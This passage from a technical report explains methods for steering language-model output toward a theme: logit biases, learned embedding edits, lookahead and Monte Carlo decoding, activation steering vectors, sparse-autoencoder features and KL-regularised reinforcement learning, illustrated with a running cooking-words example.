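The effect of a bias depends on how likely the cluster already was at that position. With δ = 2, a cluster with a probability of 40 percent gains 43 percentage points, while one at 0.01 percent gains almost nothing. Cooking words are very unlikely at most positions in a story. For example, "soup" is hardly ever a candidate after "Mara had". A moderate bias therefore acts mainly where a cooking word was already a reasonable choice, so the text can stay readable. At δ = 6, however, a cluster that had a probability of 0.01 percent comes up about once every 26 tokens, in places where it makes no sense.

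The δ needed to reach a chosen probability at one position is the new log-odds minus the old log-odds. Raising the probability from 2 to 50 percent takes a δ of ln 49, or about 3.9. This is the formula for λ from the previous section, applied to one token instead of a whole text.

Temperature changes the strength of the bias δ if the program adds δ before dividing by the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, a bias of 2 acts like a bias of 4. Words made of several tokens are harder to target. If a model splits "simmer" into "sim" and "mer", raising the score of "sim" everywhere can just as easily produce "simulation". The program can instead raise "mer" only directly after "sim", but that doesn't make "sim" more likely to appear.

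### Why a constant push differs from tilting whole texts

Suppose a language model has to fill two gaps in the text "Mara was ___, so she thought about the ___". It fills the first gap with "hungry" 10 percent of the time and "late" 90 percent of the time. It then fills the second gap with a cooking word half the time after "hungry", but only 1 percent of the time after "late". Neither "hungry" nor "late" is on the list of target words.

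| | Unsteered | Bias of 2 on each target token | Whole-text tilt, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts with "hungry" | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Texts with a cooking word | 5.9% | 15% | 32% |
| Share of cooking words that follow "late" | 15% | 42% | 15% |

The whole-text tilt makes the text more likely to say that Mara is "hungry", and cooking words follow naturally from that. The bias cannot do this, because it has no effect until a target token is a candidate. By then the text has usually said that Mara is "late", and the bias adds a word like "soup" even though it doesn't fit. Matching the tilt's 32 percent would take a bias of about 3.5, and 69 percent of the cooking words would then follow "late".

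The reason lies in the rescaling. If text x contains n(x) target tokens, a constant bias gives it the probability

$$q(x) = \frac{a(x)\,e^{\delta n(x)}}{\prod_t Z_t(x)}, \qquad Z_t = 1 - m_t + m_t e^{\delta}$$

where m_t is the cluster's probability at step t before the bias. The whole-text tilt has the same numerator but divides every text by the same constant. The bias divides by a product that differs from text to text, and this product is largest where target words came easily. It therefore takes probability away from the texts in which cooking belongs.

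*Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts* (2026) extends the exact next-token formula of the previous section to any tilt, and proves that every token except the last needs a "future correction". Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, call methods that omit this correction "myopic". Even if the score requires a sensible ending, a fixed bias on "soup" is the same whether or not the word leaves the sentence a good way to end.

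### Let labelled text choose the words

A word list for cooking is easy to write by hand, but one for a quality such as politeness is hard. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) built SWAI, which derives the list from labelled text and restricts where the bias can act. They tested it on reading level, politeness and toxicity, but someone could follow the same steps with a collection of recipes and a collection of other prose.

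First, the program counts how often each token occurs in the target texts and in the others. It then compares the token's odds in the two collections:

$$s(v) = \ln\frac{c_r + \alpha_v}{N_r + \alpha_0 - c_r - \alpha_v} - \ln\frac{c_o + \alpha_v}{N_o + \alpha_0 - c_o - \alpha_v}$$

Here c_r and c_o are the token's counts in the target and other texts, and N_r and N_o are the sizes of the two collections. The small number α_v, equal to 1 percent of the token's combined count, prevents division by zero, and α_0 is the sum of these numbers over the vocabulary. Finally, the program divides s by an estimate of its standard error:

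$$z(v) = \frac{s(v)}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{c_r+\alpha_v} + \dfrac{1}{c_o+\alpha_v}}}$$

Without that division, rare words would dominate the list. For example, a recipe collection and a comparison collection might each contain 100,000 tokens, with "soup" appearing 200 times in the recipes and 5 times in the comparison collection, and "skillet" appearing 4 times in the recipes and never in the comparison collection. "Skillet" has the higher raw score, 4.6 against 3.4, although its score is based on only four occurrences. After the division, "soup" scores 8.8 and "skillet" scores 0.9.

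The resulting tables contain more than the obvious vocabulary. The top tokens for elementary reading level included "people", "very" and the full stop, which presumably favours short sentences. Those for advanced text included "being", "as" and "by". A table built from recipes would probably pick up "minutes" and "until" as well as "soup".

During generation, SWAI takes the 100 tokens that the model ranks highest, finds the 50 of them with the highest z scores and adds 1.5 to their logits. If those 50 tokens had 40 percent of the probability before the change, they have 75 percent after it. Restricting the bias to the top 100 avoids boosting absurd candidates, but a target word ranked 101st gets no boost either. SWAI also always favours half of the candidates, even at positions where none of them has much to do with the target. In the reading-level test, 80 to 85 percent of the favoured tokens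 had a positive score for the target level, and most of the rest were missing from the table.

An and colleagues compared SWAI with prompting and with two earlier methods, GeDi and DExperts, which change logits using separately trained language models. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o classified each text into one of three reading levels or one of three degrees of politeness.

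| Method | Reading level: accuracy | Perplexity | Politeness: accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 37.1% | 11.99 | 56.7% | 18.58 |
| GeDi | 39.0% | 11.88 | 22.1% | 51.97 |
| DExperts | 35.1% | 13.12 | 68.8% | 15.62 |
| SWAI | 84.5% | 8.88 | 77.2% | 25.92 |

SWAI's lead over prompting is less impressive because the models had no chat training and so followed instructions poorly. Measured by perplexity, SWAI's texts were the most predictable in the reading-level test but less predictable than those from prompting in the politeness test. Three human readers identified the intended reading level in 63 to 78 percent of SWAI's texts, depending on the level, so people can notice the effect, though it is smaller than GPT-4o's judgments suggest.

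An and colleagues also varied the bias on the reading-level task. Accuracy rose from 64.67 percent at δ = 1.0 to 84.53 percent at 1.5, then fell gradually at 2.0 and 2.5. They attribute the decline to too strong a bias making the text less fluent and coherent, and so making its reading level harder to recognise. That is plausible, but they measured only whether the judge recognised the level, so the results don't show directly when the prose began to suffer. They also tested only one model and one task. Accuracy should also peak at some bias when steering toward cooking words, but there is little reason to expect that peak at exactly 1.5.

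Most of the steering effect comes from the score table. When the researchers shuffled the scores among tokens, accuracy in the reading-level test fell by 28 to 46 points. When they used the table for advanced text to steer toward elementary text, accuracy at the elementary level fell from 91.7 to 9.5 percent.

SWAI did worst when the target was toxic text, which it produced in only 38 percent of those cases. The limit of 100 candidates may be part of the reason, since a bias cannot raise the score of a word that is not among them.

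### Let the push depend on the context

A plain logit bias favours "soup" equally after "she stirred the" and after "she signed the". LM-Steer, which Han, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, tested mostly on GPT-2, avoids this. It changes the output word embeddings, the stored lists of numbers that the model compares with its final activation to calculate logits. Each embedding e_v becomes

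$$e'_v = e_v + \varepsilon W e_v$$

where W is a square table of learned numbers and ε is the steering strength. If c is the final activation, the logit of token v changes by ε times the product of c and We_v. Because c is different at every position, the same token can get a large push in one sentence and none in the next.

To train W, the researchers set ε to a small positive value and adjusted W until the model gave high probability to texts with the desired quality. When they also had texts with the opposite quality, they trained W on those with the sign of ε reversed. They kept the model's original weights fixed. For GPT-2 Large, W has 1.6 million numbers, about 0.2 percent of the model's size. After training, the user only has to choose ε, and can combine two qualities by adding their tables.

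Han and colleagues also trained a logit bias, which adds a separate learned constant to each token's score. Both methods steered GPT-2 Large toward positive sentiment from prompts that usually led to neutral or negative text, and comparing them shows how much the context matters.

| Method | Positive after neutral prompts | Positive after negative prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 | 50.0% | 0.0% | 29.28 |
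| Constant learned bias | 86.4% | 25.6% | 99.46 |
| LM-Steer | 90.7% | 41.2% | 41.20 |

LM-Steer changed the sentiment more than the constant bias did and disturbed the text less. The result for toxicity was less clear. LM-Steer reduced the chance of a toxic continuation from 52 to 8.9 percent, while the constant bias reduced it to 15.4 percent. The constant bias had the lower perplexity, 18.28 against 28.26, but repetition easily lowers perplexity, so this is weak evidence that its text was better.

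The texts were at most 20 tokens long, so the experiments show almost nothing about coherence over a page. One printed series, in which ε was raised in steps to steer away from toxic text, includes the continuation "What's on your mind? What's on your mind?" The method also needs access to the embeddings, which chat services rarely give. Han and colleagues warn that it controls wording better than it controls features that depend on structure or reasoning.

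*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri et al., 2019) describes an older method that uses a bag of words, meaning an unordered list, and needs no training. At each step, the program adds up the probabilities of the listed words to get m. It then calculates the gradient of ln m, which gives the direction of change in the model's stored activations that raises m fastest. It moves the activations a little in that direction, usually several times, and draws the next token from the new probabilities. A penalty on KL divergence keeps these probabilities close to those of the unsteered model.

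The gradient raises some listed words more than others. For a listed token with probability p, the slope of ln m with respect to its logit is p/m − p, and for any other token it is −p. In the five-token example from the first section, the slope is 0.67 for "soup", 0.25 for "oven" and −0.46 for "letter". So, unlike a constant bias, the gradient mainly raises the cooking word that already fits best, and it weakens as m approaches 1.

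The method is slow because each token requires repeated forward and backward passes through the model. Han and colleagues found that decoding took 270 times as long as normal, compared with 1.24 times for LM-Steer. The method also barely helped in their toxicity test, but they used a version guided by a classifier, so the result doesn't show how well the method works with word lists.

### Look ahead to the finished text

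Unlike these methods, FUDGE (Yang and Klein, 2021) accounts for how the text might continue. It trains a second model to estimate, from an unfinished text, the chance that the finished text will have the desired quality, then multiplies each candidate token's probability by that estimate. This is the exact formula from the previous section, with a learned estimate in place of the true chance of a hit.

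In the example with Mara, a perfect predictor would give a 50 percent chance of a cooking word appearing later in the text after "hungry" and a 1 percent chance after "late". Multiplying these by the model's original probabilities of 10 and 90 percent and rescaling raises "hungry" to 85 percent, which is the right value if every text must contain a cooking word. But if the predictor wrongly gives 20 percent for "late", "hungry" reaches only 22 percent, so the method depends on accurate predictions about text that has not been written yet.

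McCurdy and colleagues report that an earlier study combined FUDGE with further training of Llama 3.1 8B. The model produced a required grammatical construction 87 percent of the time when there was one target, and met the requirements 50 percent of the time when there were six. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) replaces guesses about the continuation with a calculation. It approximates the language model with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler text model for which a program can efficiently add up all possible continuations. The quality of the steering depends on how well the simple model imitates the large one.

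### Write several texts at once and keep the promising ones

Another way to look ahead is to let the model write several texts side by side and see which are going well. Loula and colleagues use a procedure called sequential Monte Carlo. The program starts a batch of texts and repeats three steps:

1. Extend each unfinished text by a token, with or without a bias.
2. Update each text's weight, according to how well it is meeting the target and how much the bias distorted its probabilities.
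3. When the weights become very uneven, draw a new batch from the old one in proportion to weight, so that promising texts get copies and poor ones disappear.

The weights correct the error caused by the constant bias. If the program starts 100 copies of the sentence about Mara, about 10 will contain "hungry" and 90 "late". When it fills the second gap with a bias of 2, it records Z, the factor by which it rescaled the probabilities, as each copy's weight. Z is 4.19 after "hungry" and 1.06 after "late". Without using a predictor, the program can then draw a new batch from these copies in proportion to their weights, which gives about 30 texts with "hungry" and 70 with "late", as the whole-text tilt requires. Lipkin and colleagues, in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, suggest that when a rule forbids tokens, a small running product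 of these factors is a sign of a poor text, because the rule excluded most of what the model would have written.

Loula and colleagues tested the procedure on computer code, database queries, a planning task and the design of molecules. It needed only a fifth to a tenth as many parallel texts as methods that check only finished texts, and its output was closer in KL divergence to the ideal distribution. These tasks have strict rules, so the results do not show how the procedure would affect a story.

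McCurdy and colleagues worked with dialogue for language learners, which is closer to ordinary prose. For each grammatical construction, they wrote two short programs. One runs after every token and looks for clues that are quick to check, such as the word "enjoy". The other parses the finished text to confirm that a verb in -ing follows. This method raised the success rate of a model with only 0.5 billion parameters from 58 to 98 percent, above the best earlier result, which came from a model 140 times larger. In some runs they also penalised any text with a word outside a learner's vocabulary, so one set of weights handled both the construction and the word list.

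For cooking words, the running check would reward a text once a listed word appears, and the final check would reject uses like "grilled suspects". But the procedure can only select from what the model writes. If a word appears in one of every 17,000 texts, a batch of 50 will almost never contain it, and there will be nothing to copy. A prompt that mentions cooking, or a moderate bias, must first make the word more common. Repeated copying also leaves many texts in the batch with the same opening, so someone who needs 50 different stories would need to run the procedure 50 times.

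## Steer by adding a direction to the model's activations

Activation steering changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its final word scores. A prompt changes the input, and a logit bias changes the scores. To get more cooking words, a user measures how the activations differ between texts about food and texts about other things, then adds that difference to the activations while the model generates text. A single number sets the strength, as with a logit bias. The method needs access to the activations, so it suits models that people run themselves, such as Llama or Gemma, and few chat services allow it.

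### Build the vector and add it

The basic recipe has four steps:

1. Collect some texts with the theme and some without it.
2. Run each text through the model and record its activation at one chosen layer.
3. Average the activations of each set and subtract one average from the other.
4. While the model writes, multiply the difference by a strength and add it to the activations at the same layer.

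In symbols, the third and fourth steps are

$$v = \frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{x \,\in\, \text{with}} h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{N_-}\sum_{x \,\in\, \text{without}} h_\ell(x) \qquad\qquad h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \gamma v$$

where h_ℓ(x) is the activation of text x at layer ℓ, N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of texts, and γ is the steering strength. Researchers call v a difference-of-means vector.

Suppose activations were three numbers long, and the cooking texts averaged (0.9, 2.1, −0.4) and the other texts (0.8, 0.3, −0.5). The difference is (0.1, 1.8, 0.1). Whatever the two sets share, such as being in English, mostly cancels out. With a strength of 2, the program adds (0.2, 3.6, 0.2) to each activation it alters. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* points out that this changes the activation's length as well as its direction, which is one reason large strengths do damage.

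The effect depends on where the vector goes in. If the program adds it after the last layer, the logit of a token with stored list e becomes

$$e \cdot (h + \gamma v) = e \cdot h + \gamma\, e \cdot v$$

leaving aside a rescaling step that most models apply just before this comparison. The extra term does not depend on the text. If e · v is 1.5 for "soup", a strength of 2 raises its logit by 3 after "she stirred the" and by 3 after "she signed the". So a vector added at the very end is just a constant logit bias, with the faults of a constant logit bias.

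When the vector is added at an earlier layer, the later layers process it together with the text so far, so it can change words that lead toward cooking but aren't cooking words themselves. In the previous section, a bias on "soup" could not make Mara "hungry" instead of "late". A vector added in the middle of the stack could, provided the later layers connect food with hunger. But the vector contains no information about how the text will end, and it keeps steering the text toward cooking after the first cooking word has appeared.

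### The weddings vector

One pair of short prompts can be enough to build a steering vector, without averaging over a collection of texts. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2, on the word "weddings" and on a blank prompt. They subtracted the blank prompt's activations from those for "weddings" at the input to layer 16 of 48, then added the difference to the model's activations with a strength of 1.

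They first tested the vector on human-written text. They sampled 300,000 documents from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Half contained at least one of nine words such as "bride", "married" and "honeymoon". They then split the documents into sentences and compared the steered and unsteered models' perplexity. Steering lowered perplexity on wedding-related sentences and left it about the same on unrelated ones.

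Perplexity could have fallen for reasons unrelated to weddings, so the researchers also checked how the probabilities of individual tokens changed. In 500 of the documents, the tokens whose probability rose most were mainly wedding words. The tokens whose probability fell most had no common theme, and their probabilities changed less.

In these tests, the steered model read sentences that already made sense, so the results show that it predicted wedding words in suitable places, but not what it would write. When Turner and colleagues had the model write, the share of texts with a wedding word rose from about 2 percent to over 90 percent at the best layer. By the formula for a yes-or-no score, a move from 2 to 90 percent requires a shift of at least 3.2 nats per text. A fixed vector will usually shift the model further than that, because it also acts at positions where no wedding word could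 follow.

The printed samples, each the best of three, are lively but strange. For one, the vector was the difference between "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". Given the opening "I went up to my friend and said", the steered model continued "I'm going to talk about the wedding in this episode of Wedding Season". The sentence is grammatical, but it reads as if it were addressed to a television audience rather than a friend.

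Measurements on a later model gave similar results. Turner and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B to continue negative film reviews in a positive tone. Steering raised the success rate from 42 to 67 percent, but it also raised the perplexity of the continuations from 6.1 to 15.2 and lowered their similarity to the opening of the review from 0.43 to 0.28. The drop in similarity matters most for coherence because it suggests that the text was drifting from its subject.

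But they found almost no change when the model with the wedding vector filled in the blanks in 29,774 general-knowledge sentences. This is a mild test because each answer is a single token. *A sober look at steering vectors for LLMs*, a review from November 2024, reports that steering vectors tend to make models worse at other tasks, often by a lot, and that many studies either don't check for this or use measures that understate it.

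### Choose the layer, the tokens and the texts

In Turner and colleagues' sweep over layers, the weddings vector already worked at the first layer, improved up to layer 6 of 48, and then declined. This doesn't fit well with their claim that the middle layers work best, since layer 6 is well before the middle.

In larger models, it is no easier to predict which layers will work. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) steered four models with 27 to 141 billion parameters toward particular words. They tried every fifth layer, and steering worked at only 20 to 40 percent of the layers on average. They also summarise a common account in which the early layers combine tokens into units, such as a person's full name, the middle layers work on these units, and the last layers select the output word. On this account, a theme should be added before the selection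 begins, but the account doesn't identify the layer where that happens. Trying every fifth layer on a few dozen prompts is quick, and there is no good substitute for it.

Steering this way requires choosing which tokens' activations to record when building the vector and which to alter when using it. In the sentence "She stirred the soup while the radio played", the activation for "She" cannot contain anything about soup, because the model reads from left to right. The activation for "soup" contains a lot about it, and the one for "played" may be mostly about the radio. Averaging over all the tokens therefore dilutes the information about soup, and recording only the last token may miss it.

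Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) report that subtle changes in how the vector was extracted made concepts that had seemed impossible to steer completely steerable. Their method picks the tokens using the model's attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones.

Turner and colleagues added the vector only at the first few positions of the prompt. This affected every later token through attention to those positions. Others add the vector at every position, which sustains the effect through a long text but also means that the model's activations are altered at every token.

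The vector contains every average difference between the two sets of texts. Recipes differ from newspaper articles in subject, but they also give orders, list quantities and use short lines. A vector built from them may turn Mara's story into a numbered list. Pairs of sentences that differ only in theme are better, such as "She stirred the soup while the radio played" and "She folded the letter while the radio played".

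Stolfo and colleagues made such pairs by running the same input with and without an instruction, such as one to use certain words, so that nothing else in the pair differed. If the texts already exist and can't be rewritten, a program can try to clean the vector afterwards. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses sparse autoencoders, which the next part explains, to remove features unrelated to the concept.

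The texts used to build the direction can matter a lot. In 2026 GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, improved the mathematics of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model that often got stuck repeating itself. Astra wrote short pairs of texts with and without repetition, built a direction from them, and edited the small model's weights to push along it. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (ZhiW, 2026) shows that the edit amounts to activation steering. It also shows that the short invented texts gave a substantially better direction than samples of the small model's real output did, presumably because the invented pairs differed in little except the repetition.

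Two checks need no generated text. The first is whether the difference between the two activations in each pair points the same way across pairs. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The second is whether the activations of the two sets are well separated. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering worked better when the similarities were high and when the sets were well separated. If the differences for cooking point in all directions, their average represents none of them well, and a higher strength will not fix that.

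### Ready-made directions from sparse autoencoders

Instead of collecting texts, one can look for a direction that someone has already found. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the language model's activations from a long list of components, only a few of which may be active at once. For an activation a, it calculates

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,a + c) \qquad\qquad \hat a = W_{\text{out}}\,f + b$$

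Here f holds the strength of every component, b and c are learned constants, and σ is a simple function that sets most entries to zero. Training minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat a - a\rVert^2 + \kappa \,\lVert f\rVert_0$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation, and the second adds a penalty of κ for each active component. Each column of W_out is a direction in the language model's activations, called a feature. Another language model reads the passages where a feature is most active and writes a short label for it. A user can search the labels for "cooking" and add the matching feature's column, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the activations.

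A theme usually involves more than one feature. Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025), in *Model Directions, Not Words*, let a program discover the themes and the features together. They used about 16,000 features from layer 10 of Gemma 2 9B and counted how often each was strongly active in each document of a collection. A topic model, which is a program that groups items occurring in the same documents, then gave every feature a weight β in every topic. In a collection of bills from the US Congress, one topic gave high weights to features for immigration status, government policy and labour conditions. The steering vector for a topic is the weighted sum of the feature directions w, scaled to a length of one:

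$$s = \frac{\sum_i \beta_i w_i}{\left\lVert \sum_i \beta_i w_i \right\rVert}$$

They also changed how the vector enters the model. Their program first removes whatever amount of s the activation already contains and then puts in a fixed amount:

$$a \leftarrow a - \big((a-b)\cdot s\big)\,s + \gamma s$$

If a passage already has 12 units of the topic, this method at a strength of 30 raises the amount to 30, while plain addition would raise it to 42. It therefore pushes less where the text is already on topic. But it also holds the amount at 30 in every position, including those where natural text would have none.

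One test of the vectors compared texts generated from the same prompt with and without steering. A language model judged which text best represented the topic, and it picked a steered text between 84 and 99 percent of the time, depending on the collection, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. With a sports vector, the prompt "A text about" produced a text about the history of a place at low strength, a rumour about the NBA draft at medium strength, and "the best-selling player in college basketball" at the highest strength.

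Zheng and colleagues conclude that steering preserves fluency, because perplexity stayed close to that of unsteered text. That is fair at the lower strengths. At the highest, perplexity rose from about 6 to between 11 and 20, and the top three of the five strengths accounted for 80 percent of the wins. Some of the rise is expected even for coherent text, since the unsteered model would assign lower probability to any text on an unusual topic, but the phrase "best-selling player" suggests that some of it reflects a loss of coherence.

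Features often steer much worse than this. Joshi, Cintas and Speakman (2026), in *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering*, give two reasons. First, a feature can respond to unrelated things. One GPT-2 feature they show is active on fish-spawning areas, transmission lines, alimony payments and alarm clocks, so adding it to steer toward one of these pushes the model toward all four. Second, a strength that suits one model can be far too small for another. Active features in Gemma-3-1B are about 160 times as strong as in GPT-2. At a strength that steered GPT-2 well, Gemma kept writing about driving to a funeral instead of about finance.

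To address the first problem, they score each feature by how much more active it is, on average, in texts on the target subject than in general text. They set negative scores to zero and divide the rest by the largest. At every token, the program multiplies each feature's score by the strength, adds the product to that feature's activity, and converts the adjusted activities back into an activation. To address the second problem, they scale the strength to the average activity of the model's features.

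This method is similar to the basic recipe. The program adds the same feature amounts at every token, which is equivalent to adding one fixed vector to the activations. That vector is a difference of means, calculated on features instead of raw activations, with the negative differences dropped.

The largest gain was for legal text, whose domain score rose 3.9-fold. This score measures how similar a generated text is to the nearest example text on the subject. Joshi and colleagues also used a classifier to identify each text's subject. Both evaluations used GPT-2 small, with 20 prompts and five repetitions.

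| Subject | Domain score, unsteered | Domain score, steered | Gain | Texts classified as on the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.140 | 0.381 | 2.7 times | 6% → 97% |
| Financial | 0.174 | 0.514 | 3.0 times | 7% → 100% |
| Legal | 0.141 | 0.554 | 3.9 times | 11% → 42% |

The subject with the largest gain in domain score did worst with the classifier. This may be because some continuations are lists of legal or financial words, like the simmering soup example at the start of this report. One legal continuation contains "appeal grounds Court proceedings Court of Appeal", and a financial one contains "EUR 1 $10 USD $15 USD investment capital". Only about 8 percent of the two-word sequences in the financial texts were distinct. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures vocabulary, not coherence, and that perplexity rose substantially at the settings with the best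 scores.

An alternative in the same test multiplied the activity of the 320 best features by six. This kept the text fluent but hardly steered it, and the legal score rose only to 0.186. An inactive feature stays at zero whatever the multiplier, so this method can strengthen a subject that has already come up but can't introduce one.

The layer mattered here as well. In GPT-2 small, steering worked at every layer from 5 to 9. At layer 11, the last, all three scores matched those without steering to three decimal places, so the intervention may not have reached the output at all.

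Features can also be used to build other steering vectors. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, trained simple classifiers on feature activity and converted their weights back into steering vectors, aiming to control five traits of a 35-billion-parameter model working as an agent. The traits turned out to share a single axis, so the vectors did not provide five separate controls. Separate vectors for cooking, baking and eating out may also share an axis.

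### Vectors built from a few words

The standard textbook example of a steering vector needs no collection of texts. To get more love into the output, subtract the activation for "hate" from the activation for "love":

$$v_\ell = h_\ell(\text{love}) - h_\ell(\text{hate})$$

Subtracting a word's opposite removes what the two words share, such as being short English words for strong feelings, but many words, such as "soup" and "thermodynamics", have no opposite.

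Schut and colleagues explain the idea with the love-minus-hate formula, but they built the vectors they tested from sentences. They chose 72 target words, including "animal", "bus" and "thermodynamics", and had ten sentences and ten open-ended prompts written for each in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. Where a word had a natural opposite, as "good" has "bad", they subtracted the sentences for the opposite. Otherwise they subtracted a general set of sentences. They counted steering as successful if the generated sentence contained the target word and did not become incoherent or stutter.

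Vectors from English sentences worked best overall, even when the model was writing in another language. Vectors for the same word in different languages were also alike, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. So someone steering a French story toward cooking could reasonably start with English sentences about food. But these results are for the best layers and for prompts such as "She took a", which "bus" completes naturally, so they are a weaker guide to steering a story that is already about something else.

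A list of tokens can also be converted directly into a vector. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to read off the words that a model is poised to output. It relies on a table of numbers, J, that describes how a small change in one layer's activations affects the model's output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that J is an average over many token positions, some of which add a lot of noise.

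If a small change d at the layer changes the final activation by Jd, it raises the logit of a token with stored list e by about e · Jd. Among all changes of the same length, the one that raises this logit most points along

$$v = J^{\top} e$$

Adding up these vectors for "soup", "oven" and "simmer" gives a cooking vector without any example texts. *Plug and Play Language Models* uses a similar gradient but recalculates it at every token, whereas this method does the averaging once, in advance. The drawback is that J describes the average effect of small changes, while steering makes large changes to the activations in one particular text.

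In *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, Makwana (2026) tried running the lens backwards in a small laptop experiment on Qwen3-1.7B. Vectors made from a couple of tokens worked very well for simple habits, such as answering in capital letters. For complex behaviours that a few words cannot express, they were brittle and prone to causing hallucinations. Cooking is easier to express in tokens than most behaviours, so the method may be worth a brief trial. But this is one person's test of one small model, and writing in capitals doesn't require the model to keep a story coherent.

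### The assumption that concepts are directions

All of these methods rely to some degree on an idea that researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. In the form that Zheng and colleagues give, every activation at a layer is a sum

$$a = b + \sum_i \alpha_i w_i$$

where b is a constant, each w_i is a direction of length one that stands for a concept a person could recognise, and α_i is the amount of that concept present. Only a few of the amounts are nonzero at a time. There are many more concepts than there are numbers in an activation, so the directions cannot all be at right angles, but they are nearly so.

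If this is right, adding γ times the cooking direction raises the amount of cooking by γ and changes almost nothing else. The side effects grow with γ, however. If the cosine similarity between the cooking and baby talk directions is 0.05, adding 40 units of cooking also adds 2 units of baby talk.

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) sets out two claims that usually come with the idea: that scaling a direction changes the intensity of its concept, and that adding two directions combines their concepts. In a note published in November 2026, Hewitt gives a counterexample to each.

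In the first experiment, he trained a single vector that steers a model toward a different task at each of four strengths. At one strength, for example, the model produces negative sentiment and none of the other three tasks. In the second, he trained two vectors that each steer well for their own task, and their sum steers for a third task unrelated to either.

Hewitt found these vectors by gradient descent, which adjusts a vector step by step until it has the desired effect. An obvious objection is that searching through an activation's thousands of dimensions may turn up oddities that no one would ever find by averaging activations from texts about food. Hewitt replies that there is no reason to call a difference of means, or a sparse autoencoder feature, more natural than a trained vector. He says that averages in spaces with so many dimensions are strange objects too, and that trained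 vectors steer better while keeping the quality of the text. Anyone who thinks naturalness matters would need to define it and show that the definition excludes his examples.

I think the reply partly succeeds. No one has such a definition, but we also can't tell from an existence proof how often an ordinary vector behaves like this.

Zheng and colleagues' topic vectors, for instance, behaved much as the hypothesis predicts. Increasing a vector's strength steadily raised the probability of documents on its topic relative to other documents, on average across topics.

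The counterexamples don't invalidate the measured results. Adding the weddings vector raised the share of texts with wedding words at the strengths and layers that Turner and colleagues tried, whether or not the model represents weddings as a direction. Hewitt himself grants that adding vectors works well and that some directions may be truly linear.

Results from one strength or one vector may not extrapolate to other strengths or to combinations of vectors. A vector that produces some cooking words at a strength of 2 may produce more of them at 4, or it may produce something else. Adding a cooking vector to a joy vector may not produce text about joyful cooking, even if each works alone. It is reasonable to start by assuming that stronger vectors have more of the same effect and that combined vectors add their effects, but each new strength and combination needs its own test.

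The counterexamples also make steering a less reliable test of what a direction represents. Hewitt's first vector would pass that test for four different tasks, depending on the steering strength.

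## Steer by further training

A steering vector gives the same push however the text will end. Further training can in principle do better, because a program can score finished texts and adjust the model's weights to make high-scoring texts more likely from the first token. The model might then learn to make Mara "hungry" early on. A trained model needs no special prompt or word list and writes at its normal speed. However, each target takes hours of computing, and the effect is hard to turn down afterwards.

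The usual tool is reinforcement learning. The model writes texts, a program gives each one a number called the reward, and training changes the weights to make high-reward texts more probable. The obvious reward for cooking words is the 0-or-1 presence score φ(x).

### Why rewarding the word alone fails

Training on that reward maximises its average, which is the share of texts that contain a cooking word. That share is 100 percent both for a model that writes a thousand different stories with a cooking word in each and for one that writes "She stirred the soup" a thousand times, so the reward does not favour the stories.

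The training rule makes the second outcome more likely. REINFORCE, one of the oldest rules, draws a text from the model and raises its probability in proportion to the reward. Acceptable texts that are already common are drawn most often, so they get most of the increases and become even more common. Each increase also applies to every token in the text, so "soup" can become more probable in places where it makes no sense.

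Khalifa and colleagues saw both kinds of damage in GPT-2, in texts that all earned the full reward. After REINFORCE training for "Vampire", many texts were little more than that word repeated to the end, and one such text appeared 1,576 times in the sample. Training for "Wikileaks" produced "The Republican party has been hacked by Wikileaks from Wikileaks from of Wikileaks".

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward itself creates the pressure toward such collapse, so the explanation researchers often give, too little exploration during training, is incomplete.

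### Charge for distance from the unsteered model

The standard remedy subtracts a penalty for moving away from the unsteered model:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[\varphi(x)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,a)$$

Here π(x) is the probability of text x under the model in training, a(x) is its probability under the unsteered model, and β is the penalty per nat. Suppose the unsteered model writes a certain soup sentence once in a million texts. A model that writes only that sentence has a KL divergence from the unsteered model of ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 1.38, which is more than the full reward of 1.

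The best possible model under this objective is the exponential tilt with λ = 1/β. To see why, call the tilt p, so that p(x) = a(x)e^{φ(x)/β}/Z. Solving for a(x) and putting the result into J makes the reward cancel:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)$$

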